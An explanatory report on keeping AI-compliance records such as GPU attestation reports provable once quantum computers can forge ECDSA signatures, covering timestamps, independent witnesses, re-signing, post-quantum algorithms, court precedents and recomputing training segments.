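Computers called *miners* compete to create each block by searching for an input that gives a very small hash. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that this took about 2⁷⁹ attempts per block in June 2026. A forger in 2036 who wanted to put a false hash into a 2028 block would have to redo the work for that block and the roughly 420,000 after it, and overtake the honest miners.

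A quantum computer would give an attacker very little help in redoing the mining for an old block. It can search faster with Grover's algorithm, but 100 quantum computers sharing the search would be only about ten times faster than one, while 100 ordinary machines would be 100 times faster than one. *Quantum Horizon* concludes that a quantum miner would be thousands of times slower than today's specialised hardware. An attacker could forge the transaction's elliptic-curve signature, but this wouldn't change the transaction already in the old block.

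Babbush and colleagues describe a less direct danger. If thieves with quantum computers stole enough bitcoin to make its price collapse, mining could become unprofitable. With few miners left to defend the chain, rewriting old blocks would become cheaper. Copies of the chain saved earlier would still show the original blocks, so witnesses would be wise to store the block headers, which take up about 4 megabytes a year.

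Block times are also imprecise because each miner enters its own. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) found that 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks had an earlier time than the block before, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes. Todd considers the times very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) concludes that errors of hours make the blockchain unsuitable for accurate timestamping. However, a compliance record rarely needs to be dated to the hour.

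Some miners might backdate blocks. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposes taking the latest time in N consecutive blocks, starting with the one that contains the hash, and adding two hours for honest errors. The date is then wrong only if dishonest miners made all N blocks. If they have 20% of the mining power and N is 6, the chance that they made all six is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%.

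Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that dishonest miners needn't win six blocks in a row, because they could build a rival branch of the chain over time. Todd agreed that he had assumed they wouldn't spend money on this. He added that a reader with an up-to-date copy of the chain would reject the branch, because it would contain less work than the real one. However, dishonest miners with more than half of the mining power could exclude honest blocks, and the times would then be of little use as evidence.

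The most likely failure is that a developer never downloads the full timestamp proof. OpenTimestamps returns a stamp within about a second, but that stamp only points to a public server that will have the full proof a few hours later. A developer who keeps only the stamp could find in 2036 that the server no longer exists.

### Seven witnesses

Suppose seven witnesses keep a developer's roots, and the regulator accepts a date if at least four have the same root. Each witness has a 10% chance of losing its copy or becoming corrupt by 2036, and these failures are independent. The regulator can't establish the date if four or more witnesses fail:

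35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027

If seven independent witnesses each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least four fail is about 0.27%. This calculation treats a lost copy as being as harmful as a false one. In practice, three honest witnesses with matching roots would still be strong evidence if the other four had only lost theirs.

The result changes a lot if some witnesses fail together, for example because they have the same owner:

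| Arrangement | Chance that four or more fail |
|---|---|
| Seven separate owners | 0.27% |
| One owner runs three witnesses, the rest are separate | 3.4% |
| One owner runs four witnesses, the rest are separate | 10% |

If one owner runs four of the seven witnesses, the regulator is no safer than with one witness. The same is true if four witnesses use one cloud provider that loses their data, or if one government can order four of them to replace a root. A shared signature algorithm is worse, because breaking it makes all seven countersignatures forgeable.

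Kept roots avoid that problem, but they still share a hash function unless the developer issues a second root that uses another one.

Witnesses in a network can easily end up depending on one organisation. Sigsum's first production policy relies on three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, points out that all three have the same parent company, and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* acknowledges that Google's TrustFabric team was the only organisation behind ArmoredWitness, a network of dedicated witness devices, and calls for more independent organisations.

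A dishonest developer might also show different versions of its log to different witnesses. If four of seven witnesses must countersign, one corrupt witness would be enough for this to work, because it could countersign one version with three honest witnesses and another version with the other three.

Syta and colleagues give the standard solution, which is to require 2f + 1 countersignatures when at most f of 3f + 1 witnesses are dishonest. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 witnesses, so they share at least one honest witness, who won't countersign conflicting versions. With seven witnesses, f is 2 and the reader needs five countersignatures. Requiring five instead of four raises the chance of being unable to establish a date from 0.27% to about 2.6%. A regulator who can ask all seven witnesses for their kept roots may prefer to require only four, because conflicting answers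 would reveal the second version.

### What a witness can't confirm

A witness confirms that a root existed, and the hashes connect the record to that root. As with a timestamp, neither shows that the record is accurate, and Mih would forbid keepers from presenting a witness's confirmation as evidence that it is.

A developer could also log two conflicting versions of a record, one putting a training run above the computing limit and one putting it below, and later reveal whichever is more convenient. Todd gives the example of someone who timestamps two conflicting chat logs. The regulator can prevent this by asking for every record in a given stretch of the log. The Merkle proofs show whether any are missing, so the developer would have to reveal both versions.

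Witnesses don't help if a developer puts two versions of a record in separate logs, since no witness can prove that the developer has only one log. A regulator would need to register each developer's log in advance and ignore any others.

Witnesses add nothing to a record that the developer withheld at the time, even if it is genuine. If the developer deletes a logged record, the witnesses can't restore it because they never had it. But they can still show how many records the log contained, so the developer can't pretend the missing one never existed.

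### What a root reveals to a rival

A root reveals nothing useful about the records' contents, but Mih notes that a checkpoint shows the log's size and how often the keeper issues checkpoints. A rival who sees the checkpoints could use them to estimate how many AI chips a developer is running. If each chip makes one record an hour and the log grows by 100,000 records an hour, the developer has about 100,000 chips running. A jump to 150,000 records an hour would reveal an expansion before any announcement.

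The developer could hide this by adding dummy entries until every hour had 200,000. It could also give full checkpoints only to witnesses it trusted and publish a single hash in a newspaper or blockchain. The hash wouldn't show the size of the log.

A Merkle proof can reveal more than a root does, because it includes the hash of the neighbouring record. If that record is a short line with a chip's serial number and the word "pass", a rival can hash every plausible line until one matches. Adding 32 random bytes to each record before hashing it prevents this, even if the rival has a quantum computer.

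If a developer issued a root only when it finished a training run, the timing of the roots would also reveal when each run ended. Issuing roots at fixed intervals avoids this.

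## Can an archive be signed again with newer algorithms?

*Re-signing* an archive of ECDSA-signed records means adding quantum-safe signatures to them, which takes little work. The term covers four different acts, depending on who signs. Suppose that in 2036 a regulator receives a GPU report dated 2028. It has a new quantum-safe signature, but nobody timestamped the report and no witness covered it.

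| Who signs in 2036 | What the regulator may conclude |
|---|---|
| The chip, with a new key | The chip still works, and someone had the record by 2036 |
| The company that ran the chip | The company now stands by the record |
| The archive's custodian | The custodian now has the record and vouches for its own account of receiving it |
| The holder of the secret behind the old key | The true key holder, not a quantum forger, approves the record now |

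None of these signatures shows that the report dates from 2028. Each signer could have signed a file forged that morning, and the signature would still verify. Only a stamp or a root kept by a witness can show that the file is older than the signatures.

### The chip, the company and the custodian

An attestation key normally signs only the chip's own measurements. For its switch trays, NVIDIA states that only the attesting component can use its key, so nobody can submit an old report for a new signature. Someone could get around this by sending a 256-bit hash of the 2028 report as the nonce, which the chip would include in a freshly signed report. But the chip keeps no record of what it measured in 2028, so it would also sign the hash of a false report.

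A company's signature shows only that the company vouches for the report. A regulator learns almost nothing from this when the report helps the company, because a company willing to forge a report would also be willing to sign it. The signature is more useful when the report harms the company, because it rules out denial. For example, a developer that has signed a report of unapproved firmware with a quantum-safe key can't later blame a quantum forger.

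A regulator could use this by requiring developers to sign the Merkle root of their whole archive before the cut-off date, when nobody yet knows which records will matter. The regulator's own copy of the root would also establish the date.

If an independent archive received the report in 2028 and noted the day, it can vouch from its own records that the report existed by then, and its new signature protects that statement from forgery. If it took over the files from the developer in 2035, it can vouch for them only from 2035. The custodian should therefore sign a statement of when it received each batch and when it checked the chips' signatures. Without that statement, according to CENSUS, a new signature shows only when the files were signed again.

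### Proving knowledge of an older secret

A quantum attacker can use Shor's algorithm to find the private key d from the public key Q. But if the key's holder made d by hashing an earlier secret, called a *seed*, the attacker can't reverse the hash to find the seed. In *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Lifted Signatures*, Sattath and Wyborski (2023) use the seed to turn a classical key pair into a quantum-safe one without changing the keys, a method they call *signature lifting*.

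It relies on Picnic, a signature scheme that Chase and colleagues published in 2017. Picnic can build a signature from any function f that is hard to reverse. The private key is a number x and the public key is f(x). Each signature is tied to one message and proves that the signer knows x without revealing it.

Sattath and Wyborski apply this to owners of bitcoin who don't move their coins to quantum-safe keys in time. They describe two versions:

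- *Key lifting* works when the public has seen only a hash of Q, as with many Bitcoin addresses. The owner proves knowledge of Q. Once Q becomes public the method is useless, because anyone who has seen Q can make the same proof.
- *Seed lifting* works when a wallet hashed a seed to produce its keys. Common Bitcoin wallets apply the hash 2,048 times to get a master secret, from which they calculate all their keys. The owner reveals the master secret and proves knowledge of the number that went into the last hash. A checker calculates Q from the master secret and compares it with the known key.

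Seed lifting reveals a wallet's master secret, and anyone who sees that secret can calculate the wallet's classical private keys without a quantum computer. An owner should therefore use seed lifting only after people have stopped accepting the classical signatures.

Key lifting won't work for AI chips, because their certificates contain Q in full. Seed lifting is closer to working for the H100, which derives its attestation key from a fused secret, probably using a hash. But the chip would have to make the proof itself, since the secret stays inside it. It would also have to run the firmware of 2028, because other firmware gives a different key, and that firmware presumably contains no code for lifting. A plain ECDSA key that the factory fused as a random number can't be lifted at all, because it wasn't derived with a hash.

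Proof size is a smaller problem. A Picnic signature built on SHA-256 took 618 kilobytes in 2017. Each chip could sign one Merkle root over all its old records, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 62 gigabytes. Later work cut Picnic signatures below 50 kilobytes, but it used a cipher chosen to give short proofs, and an existing chip can't change the function that made its key. The designer of a new chip could plan for lifting, but including ML-DSA would be simpler.

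### Why old chips can't do the work

By 2036 an operator may have scrapped or sold the chip that made a report in 2028. A chip still in service has its original fused identity and probably lacks the circuits or firmware for quantum-safe signatures.

A firmware update might fill that gap. ML-DSA calculates its key pair from a 32-byte seed, so firmware could in principle derive a new key from the chip's fused secret. The manufacturer would then have to certify the new public key, and would probably rely on a signature from the old ECDSA key to confirm which chip it came from. This works only before the break date, because afterwards anyone with a quantum computer could forge that signature for a key of their own. It is unclear whether existing GPUs would allow such an update.

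The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) describes a similar warning from the NSA in December 2026 about hardware roots of trust, the parts of a chip that hold its keys and check its firmware. The agency said the algorithms in these parts may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. Buyers who don't get quantum-resistant protection at purchase may later have to replace the hardware.

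### Which chips can sign with quantum-safe keys

The most visible effort to change this is Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established in 2022. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, lists data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives as the design's targets. The group released version 2.1 in October 2025. Microsoft reports that this version supports ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based standard for agreeing encryption keys, with protection against attackers who infer keys from physical signals such as power use.

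The design also covers the chip's firmware. In July, CHIPS Alliance (2025) published the version 2.0 specification, which has separate descriptors for a manufacturer's elliptic-curve and quantum-safe keys. Protecting the firmware matters for attestation because an attacker who could forge firmware signatures might get a genuine chip to run their own firmware.

However, CHIPS Alliance released source code for a circuit, which each chipmaker must still build into a product, and some products contain an older version. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) lists AMD, ASPEED and Axiado as companies integrating Caliptra. At that time, quantum-safe algorithms were still the top priority on the roadmap for version 2.0. A chip with Caliptra may therefore still attest with ECDSA alone.

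It isn't clear whether any AI accelerator or server processor on sale in late 2026 signs its attestation reports with ML-DSA. Buyers should ask specifically about the reports, because a vendor could call a chip quantum-safe based only on its encryption or firmware checks.

### Signing new records twice

Once chips can use ML-DSA, they can sign each new report with both a classical and a quantum-safe key. The reader should accept the report only if both signatures pass. If either were enough, a forger would need to break only the weaker one. With both required, ECDSA protects the report if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA or its software before the break date, and ML-DSA protects it afterwards.

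A forger could still leave out the ML-DSA signature and claim that the chip hadn't yet started using it. To prevent this, the manufacturer should publish the date from which each chip signs twice, and the reader should reject any report dated later that has only one signature. A report forged with an earlier date would still be subject to the cut-off rule for classical records.

Double signing stops the backlog growing, but only gradually. If a developer with 100,000 chips replaced a quarter of them each January from 2028, and each chip made one record an hour, the old chips would produce about 1.3 billion more ECDSA-only records before the last of them was replaced in January 2031.

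Verifiers could close most of this gap sooner. A remote verifier is ordinary software, so its operator could add an ML-DSA signature to its tokens without waiting for new chips. The verifier checks the chip's ECDSA signature within seconds, while ECDSA is still secure, and the token preserves the result as long as it includes a hash of the report. A reader in 2036 would have to trust the verifier's operator, so the operator should be independent of the developer.

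A doubly signed report still needs a timestamp, because quantum-safe signatures carry no date either.

### Comparing ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

The main candidates for an archive's own signatures are the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA. The table compares their strongest versions. SLH-DSA-256s makes smaller signatures than SLH-DSA-256f but takes longer to make them.

| Signature | Size in bytes | One root a day, for a year | Every record from 100,000 chips, for a year |
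|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 35 kilobytes | 84 gigabytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 1.7 megabytes | 4.1 terabytes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,792 | 10.9 megabytes | 26 terabytes |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 49,856 | 18.2 megabytes | 44 terabytes |
| ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s | 34,419 | 12.6 megabytes | 30 terabytes |

ML-DSA is the natural choice for a chip that signs every hour, because its signatures are about a sixth of the size and Caliptra already has a circuit for it. For an archive, the choice depends more on how long the mathematics behind each algorithm is likely to resist attack.

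### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-DSA computes its public key as t = As₁ + s₂, where A is a public grid of numbers and s₁ and s₂ are secret lists of small numbers. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ with ordinary algebra. With s₂ added, finding s₁ means searching for a nearby point in a *lattice*, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this. To make the scheme faster, its designers gave A a pattern, so that each 256 by 256 block can be computed from one of its rows. Cryptographers call lattices with this kind of pattern *structured*.

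On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. One claims a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in the matrix A. With earlier attacks, doubling the block size n roughly doubles the number of digits in the step count. The new algorithm would take about n^(c log n) steps, where c depends on the number of blocks, so increasing n from 256 to 512 would add only about a quarter to the number of digits.

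The new attack must therefore be faster for large enough blocks, but the blocks in ML-DSA are small. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up needs blocks far larger than any in the standards. ML-DSA's higher security levels use more blocks, which increases c, but keep the block size n at 256.

An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the scale of the attack as "galactic", a computing term for methods that outperform others only on impossibly large problems. Breaking even ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By comparison, Google's circuit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2²⁶ of its most resource-intensive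 operations. The group concluded that organisations should continue moving to quantum-safe algorithms, because delay would leave them with signatures that are much easier to break. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

The findings are still a reason not to rely on ML-DSA alone for decades. The same review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether they will make ML-DSA easier to break. Anthropic called its findings "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A few months earlier, the company had also found a weakness in HAWK, another lattice signature scheme. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that one researcher developed that attack with Claude in a week. HAWK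 was a candidate that nobody had deployed, so the attack did no damage, but it shows how quickly researchers can now develop one.

Supporters of lattices can reply that a scheme earns trust through public attacks of this kind. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT made this argument in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and it has force. Anthropic also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. But while a website can switch algorithms after bad news and lose little, an archive keeper who learned of a lattice break late would have to work out which ML-DSA signatures were made before the break.

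### One root a day

SLH-DSA avoids this problem because it relies on hash functions, which the lattice attack doesn't affect. An archive with a Merkle tree already depends on a hash function, and if that function failed, the tree would fail whatever signature was on the root. Signing the root with SLH-DSA therefore adds almost no new mathematical assumption, whereas signing it with ML-DSA adds a large one.

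An archive can also sign rarely, for example by combining each day's 24 hourly roots into one and signing that. With SLH-DSA-256s, the daily signatures would take up 10.9 megabytes a year. Each may take an ordinary processor up to a second or so, which would be a problem for a busy web server but not for an archive that signs once a day.

SLH-DSA signatures could be shorter for an archive, because the standard versions allow one key to sign 2⁶⁴ times and an archive signing daily would need only about 3,650 signatures in ten years. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft with extra versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times, which allows shorter signatures.

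The keeper could add an ML-DSA-87 signature, which would take another 1.7 megabytes a year. The review group encourages combining signatures based on different mathematics, and recommends the highest security level that each application can support. A second signature also protects against a programming error in the first, if different software produces it and the two keys are kept in different places. ML-DSA-87 may also help legally, because the NSA's approved suite for national security systems includes it, and an archive may have to satisfy readers with different rules.

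Timestamping authorities face the same choice, and their signatures protect an old record more than the keeper's signature does. A regulator should therefore ask which algorithms both the keeper and the authority use.

### Preserving the old evidence instead

CENSUS argues that organisations should preserve old signatures under renewable timestamps instead of re-signing everything, because re-signing millions of documents is expensive and creates a new signing event without preserving the origin of the first one. CENSUS has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the cost argument is weak for AI records, since a keeper could re-sign a whole archive by signing one Merkle root. The argument about origin is much stronger. A chip's ECDSA signature from 2028, with proof that it existed in 2028, is evidence from the chip, whereas the company's ML-DSA signature from 2036 is evidence only from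 the company.

Re-signing can destroy evidence if a keeper treats the new signature as a replacement. Suppose an archive converts its old reports to a new file format, signs the converted files and deletes the originals. The conversion changes the bytes, so the chip's signature, the old timestamps and the witnesses' roots no longer match. The archive would have lost several independent pieces of evidence, leaving only its own word that the reports are authentic. A keeper that wants a new format should convert a copy and keep the original files with all their signatures and timestamps.

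## What can an unprotected record still prove to a regulator or court?

Suppose that in 2036 a regulator has a GPU report dated 2028, protected only by its ECDSA signature, and anyone with a quantum computer can forge such signatures. Under a cut-off rule, the signature no longer counts as proof. The report can still be useful evidence, because courts can judge it as they judged invoices and ships' logs for centuries without cryptography, by hearing from the people who kept it and comparing it with other evidence. Its value now depends on which party has to prove what, and on what evidence other people kept.

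### Electronic records in US courts

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a record to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. The rule doesn't require a signature. One accepted method is to describe the process or system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results. For the GPU report, an engineer could testify about how the data centre collected reports in 2028, where it stored them and who had access.

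Since 2017, a written certificate has often been able to replace a witness in authenticating electronic records. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the new rules combine this method with an older procedure for certifying business records. Under Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a qualified person certifies that the record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. According to JD Supra, the copy must have the same hash as the original.

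Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* notes that a Rule 902(13) certificate doesn't need the usual groundwork for business records, such as evidence that staff kept them routinely. This suits chip reports, which few companies have a reason to file. The party offering the certificate must notify its opponent in advance, and *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* explains that this gives the opponent time to prepare a challenge before trial. The opponent can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay or relevance.

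The federal rules have no list of approved algorithms, so a break in ECDSA wouldn't automatically exclude any record. A Rule 902(14) certificate would remain sound because it relies on a hash, but it shows only that the copy matches the file on the disk, which would also be true of a forged file. It would be harder to honestly give a Rule 902(13) certificate based on the signature check, because a forged report would also pass. The certifier would have to rely on how the archive stored the files and controlled access to them. According to Justia's *Rule 902*, courts may also accept that a process is accurate without hearing evidence on it. That would be unwise for ECDSA once a break was public.

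Getting an unprotected record admitted is easier than persuading a judge or jury to rely on it. They decide how much the record is worth, and the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence doesn't persuade them. In a civil penalty case, the government must usually show that a violation is more likely than not. In a criminal case, it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An unprotected report of unapproved firmware, supported by one former employee, might therefore be enough for a fine but not for a conviction.

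### Electronic records in the EU

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation sets the legal effect of electronic signatures and related services. It gives the strongest effect to *qualified* services, whose providers are supervised by national authorities.

| Protection | What the court starts from | Who has to change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature, such as a GPU's | The record is admissible, with no presumption in its favour | The party relying on the record |
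| Qualified signature | It has the same effect as a handwritten signature | In Germany, the opponent, with facts that raise serious doubt |
| Qualified timestamp | The date is right and the data are unchanged | The opponent |
| Qualified archive (added in 2024) | The data are intact and their stated origin is right, for as long as the archive keeps them | The opponent |

The GPU report is in the top row because a chip's attestation key has no qualified certificate. A court can't reject the report merely because it is electronic, but the party relying on it has to show that it is genuine. If the developer had put a qualified timestamp on the report in 2028, the developer's opponent would have to disprove the date.

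eIDAS does not automatically end these presumptions when an algorithm is broken. The opponent would have to present the break as evidence, and a court would probably find it persuasive if nobody had renewed the timestamp. eIDAS also requires qualified preservation services to use methods that can keep a signature trustworthy after its technology is out of date, which in practice means renewal.

German law requires holders of data signed with qualified signatures to renew its protection. If a holder fails to do so, the lapse itself is likely to raise the serious doubt that defeats the presumption of authenticity. The court can still consider the file, but the holder must prove by other means that it is genuine.

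A developer can also bear the burden of proof outside court. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate on request that the system meets the Act's requirements. If its only evidence is an unprotected log, it has to persuade the regulator that the log is true. A regulator that fines the provider based on the same log has to defend the log if the provider appeals.

### The Sydney speed-camera case

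No court appears to have ruled on a signature that a quantum computer could forge, but courts have dealt with older cryptography whose security was in doubt. The best-known case concerned a driver accused of speeding in a Sydney school zone. The camera protected each photo with MD5, a hash function for which researchers at Shandong University had found collisions in 2004.

According to The Register's *Chinese boffins provoke Oz speed camera kerfuffle* (2005), the magistrate gave the roads authority eight weeks to find an expert who would testify that nobody had altered the photos. The Daily Telegraph's *All speed camera fines in doubt* reports that the authority's lawyers then told the court they couldn't find one. The magistrate dismissed the case and awarded the driver AU$3,300 in costs.

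The magistrate in the Australian speed camera case didn't find that anyone had altered the photo, or that anyone could have. Researchers had built two files with the same MD5 hash, but tampering would have required changing the speed on an existing photo without changing its hash, which they couldn't do. Markowitz's 2005 mailing-list comment, *Motorist wins case after maths whizzes break speed camera code*, argues that the driver won only because the prosecution brought no expert, and that citing Gödel's theorem would have worked too. The Irish Times' *Australian case raises questions about digital speed cameras* reports that the roads authority called the decision a one-off and remained confident in its system. A local magistrate's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

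The case shows that sound evidence can fail when nobody is prepared to answer doubts about it. A regulator that relies on old GPU reports will need an expert who can explain what a quantum computer can and cannot forge.

New South Wales responded by making camera evidence harder to challenge. Under the state's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Evidence) Act 2006* (2006), an approved security code on a photo is *prima facie* evidence that nobody has altered it. This means a court may accept that the photo is unaltered unless the other side rebuts it, which only someone with specialised knowledge can do. The roads minister's speech in NSW Legislative Council Hansard's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Evidence) Bill* (2006) doesn't mention MD5. He was concerned about another ruling, under which "even slight or unconvincing evidence" could defeat a camera's photo and certificate. The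 prosecution still had to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The state kept MD5 when it added stronger hash functions in 2008, and its *Road Transport (General) Regulation 2021* (2021), as originally made, still listed MD5 among the approved codes. This was tolerable for photos because nobody can alter an existing photo and keep its MD5 hash. A similar law for ECDSA would be dangerous because it would presume that a record was genuine even when a quantum attacker could have forged it.

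### Stolen bank cards and Polish tenders

Disputes over stolen bank cards in German courts are a closer parallel. Thieves had withdrawn money with the correct PIN, and customers who said they had kept it secret argued that the thieves must have broken the bank's encryption. One system used a 56-bit key, which by the late 1990s was short enough to find by trying every possible key. According to a press report that Muller circulated on a cryptography mailing list, a Frankfurt court held a bank responsible after an expert testified that thieves could work out the PIN from the card alone.

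The Federal Court of Justice took the opposite view of a newer system in 2004. *Savings Bank liability for abuse of an ec-card* (2009), a translation with commentaries by Martin Eßer and Thomas Kritter, describes a customer whose purse was stolen in September 2000. Someone withdrew 2,000 marks with her card that day and the next. By then the bank used a 128-bit key, and an expert testified that nobody could calculate it, however much they spent. The court found prima facie evidence that she had kept the PIN with her card. It gave less weight to earlier rulings on the 56-bit system.

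The bank still had the burden of proof, and it would have had to prove its case in full if the customer had shown in detail that something unusual could have happened. *Der Anscheinsbeweis* reports that the same court confirmed the ruling in 2011 but limited it to withdrawals with the original card. A correct PIN is therefore much weaker evidence if a thief could have copied the card. The same reasoning fits an attestation key, since anyone who calculates it can produce the chip's signatures without the chip. Kreditwesen (2015) concludes from a later judgment that banks breach their duty of care if they use outdated security technology. That conclusion could also count against a developer that knowingly left its archive protected by ECDSA alone.

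The lower court had asked whether anyone could have broken the key on the day of the theft, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld its reasoning. That was the right day to consider, because the banks' machines recorded the withdrawals as they happened. If a report is dated 2028 but a regulator first sees it in 2036, a judge should ask whether anyone could have forged it by 2036.

Polish law required a switch away from the hash function SHA-1 in advanced electronic signatures from 1 July 2018. That September, a company bidding for a computer contract signed with SHA-1, and in December the National Appeals Chamber, which hears procurement disputes, held its signature invalid. *National Appeals Chamber (KIO) stories*, by the lawyer Anna Prigan, argues that the law did not make such signatures invalid and that the ministry still allowed SHA-1 for checking them. *SHA*, also published by In Principle,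 adds that the deadline applied to trust service providers, software makers and public bodies, not to bidders.

The town of Mikołów rejected a building firm's bid because the tender website had signed it with SHA-1. In Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza's *KIO 156/19* (2019), the chamber ordered the town to withdraw the rejection and reassess the bid. The firm had argued both that the law didn't invalidate SHA-1 signatures and that its signature used the stronger SHA-256, so the order alone doesn't show that the chamber had changed its view of SHA-1. Still, the dispute arose because the law set a deadline without specifying what would happen to signatures that missed it. A cut-off rule for AI records should specify whether a late or unprotected record is inadmissible or only needs supporting evidence.

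### What can support an unprotected AI record

A forger who recovers a chip's key can make the report consistent with itself, but can't easily change what other people recorded in 2028. The strength of supporting evidence therefore depends on how independent the people who could have altered it are from the suspect. The table assumes that the developer is the suspect and that nobody published a hash at the time.

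| Evidence | What it can show | Who could have altered it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chain of custody | Who held the file, and when | The developer's staff | Weak |
| Copy held by a cloud provider | The file existed when the provider received it | The provider, or an intruder | Strong if the provider has no stake in the developer |
| Copy held by a customer | The same | The customer | Strong unless the customer benefits from it |
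| The verifier's list of challenges | The verifier issued the report's nonce on a given day | Whoever runs the verifier | Strong if a regulator runs it, weak if the developer does |
| Cloud invoices and payments | How many chip-hours the developer bought | The provider and developer together, though the bank has its own records | Fairly strong |
| Electricity bills | How much power the site used | The utility | Strong for the total only |
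| Shipping and customs records | Which chips arrived, and where | The manufacturer, carrier and customs office, each for its own copy | Strong for the delivery only |

A *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who held a file, when they received it and how they stored it. It is weak evidence in the developer's favour because the developer writes it. But it can help an honest developer rebut an outsider's forgery by showing that nobody added the forged file to the archive in 2028 and that the developer's staff exported every report from the week in question on a known date.

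The provider's independence needs checking too, because some cloud companies have invested heavily in the AI developers they serve. Even an independent provider may have kept only a file name and an upload date, which wouldn't show whether the contents had changed.

A regulator's list of challenges is much weaker evidence if the regulator didn't also keep the chip's answers, or at least their hashes, because the developer could copy the nonce from a genuine 2028 challenge into a false report.

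A regulator or court can use electricity bills to test a claim about the size of a training run. Suppose a developer claims that its 2028 run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the run needed 6.25 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, it used about 9 gigawatt-hours. If the utility billed the site for 30 gigawatt-hours during the run, the developer has to explain the other 21. If it billed only 5, the run didn't happen there as described.

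*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise version that uses power meters and other sensors in the data centre. Checkers would compare the readings with the power that the declared work should have needed. Estimating that figure for a given job is still a research problem. Electricity bills are less precise, but a regulator in 2036 can still request the bills from 2028 if the utility has kept them, even if no one installed meters at the time.

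Witnesses can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are the methods states could introduce most readily, since they need no new technology. But their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people knew of a violation and on their loyalty. After eight years, witnesses may have forgotten which firmware a rack ran, though they will probably remember whether the company trained a second, much larger model.

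### Recomputing part of a training run

A regulator can check the record of a training run by rerunning part of the run and seeing whether it gets the same result. This test is specific to computing records, because a regulator can't, for example, recreate a chemical plant's output from 2028.

A developer trains a model in many small steps. In each step, the program runs a batch of data through the model and uses the result to adjust the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and the other values needed to resume training. This differs from a transparency log's checkpoint, which is a signed message. A regulator could use the saved copies as follows.

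1. The developer hands over the hashes of all its checkpoints, together with a description of the code, data and settings. This fixes its story before it knows which parts the regulator will test.
2. The regulator picks some segments between neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. For each segment, the regulator loads the earlier checkpoint and runs the same code on the same data.
4. It compares the result with the later checkpoint, and counts the operations that the segment needed.

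If the results match, the claimed code and data do turn one checkpoint into the next. The regulator can then estimate the operations in the whole run from the segments it counted. Neither step depends on a signature, so both work just as well after a quantum computer breaks the signature scheme.

Checking only some segments saves a lot of work. Suppose the developer faked 100 of 1,000 segments. If the regulator tests 30 at random, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one fake. But if the developer faked only one segment, the chance is 3%. A single fake segment can matter a great deal, because a developer could begin the declared run with a model it had already trained in secret. The regulator should therefore always test the first segment and check that the run started from random weights, which the program can regenerate from a short stored number.

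The main costs are computing and storage. Repeating 30 segments of the 6.25 million chip-hour run would take 187,500 chip-hours, or about $375,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the model has a trillion parameters and the developer stores 12 bytes for each, one checkpoint takes 12 terabytes and 1,000 take 12 petabytes, which would fill 600 large hard drives. Keeping only 100 checkpoints would cut storage by 90%, but each segment would be ten times longer, so testing 30 of them would mean repeating 30% of the run.

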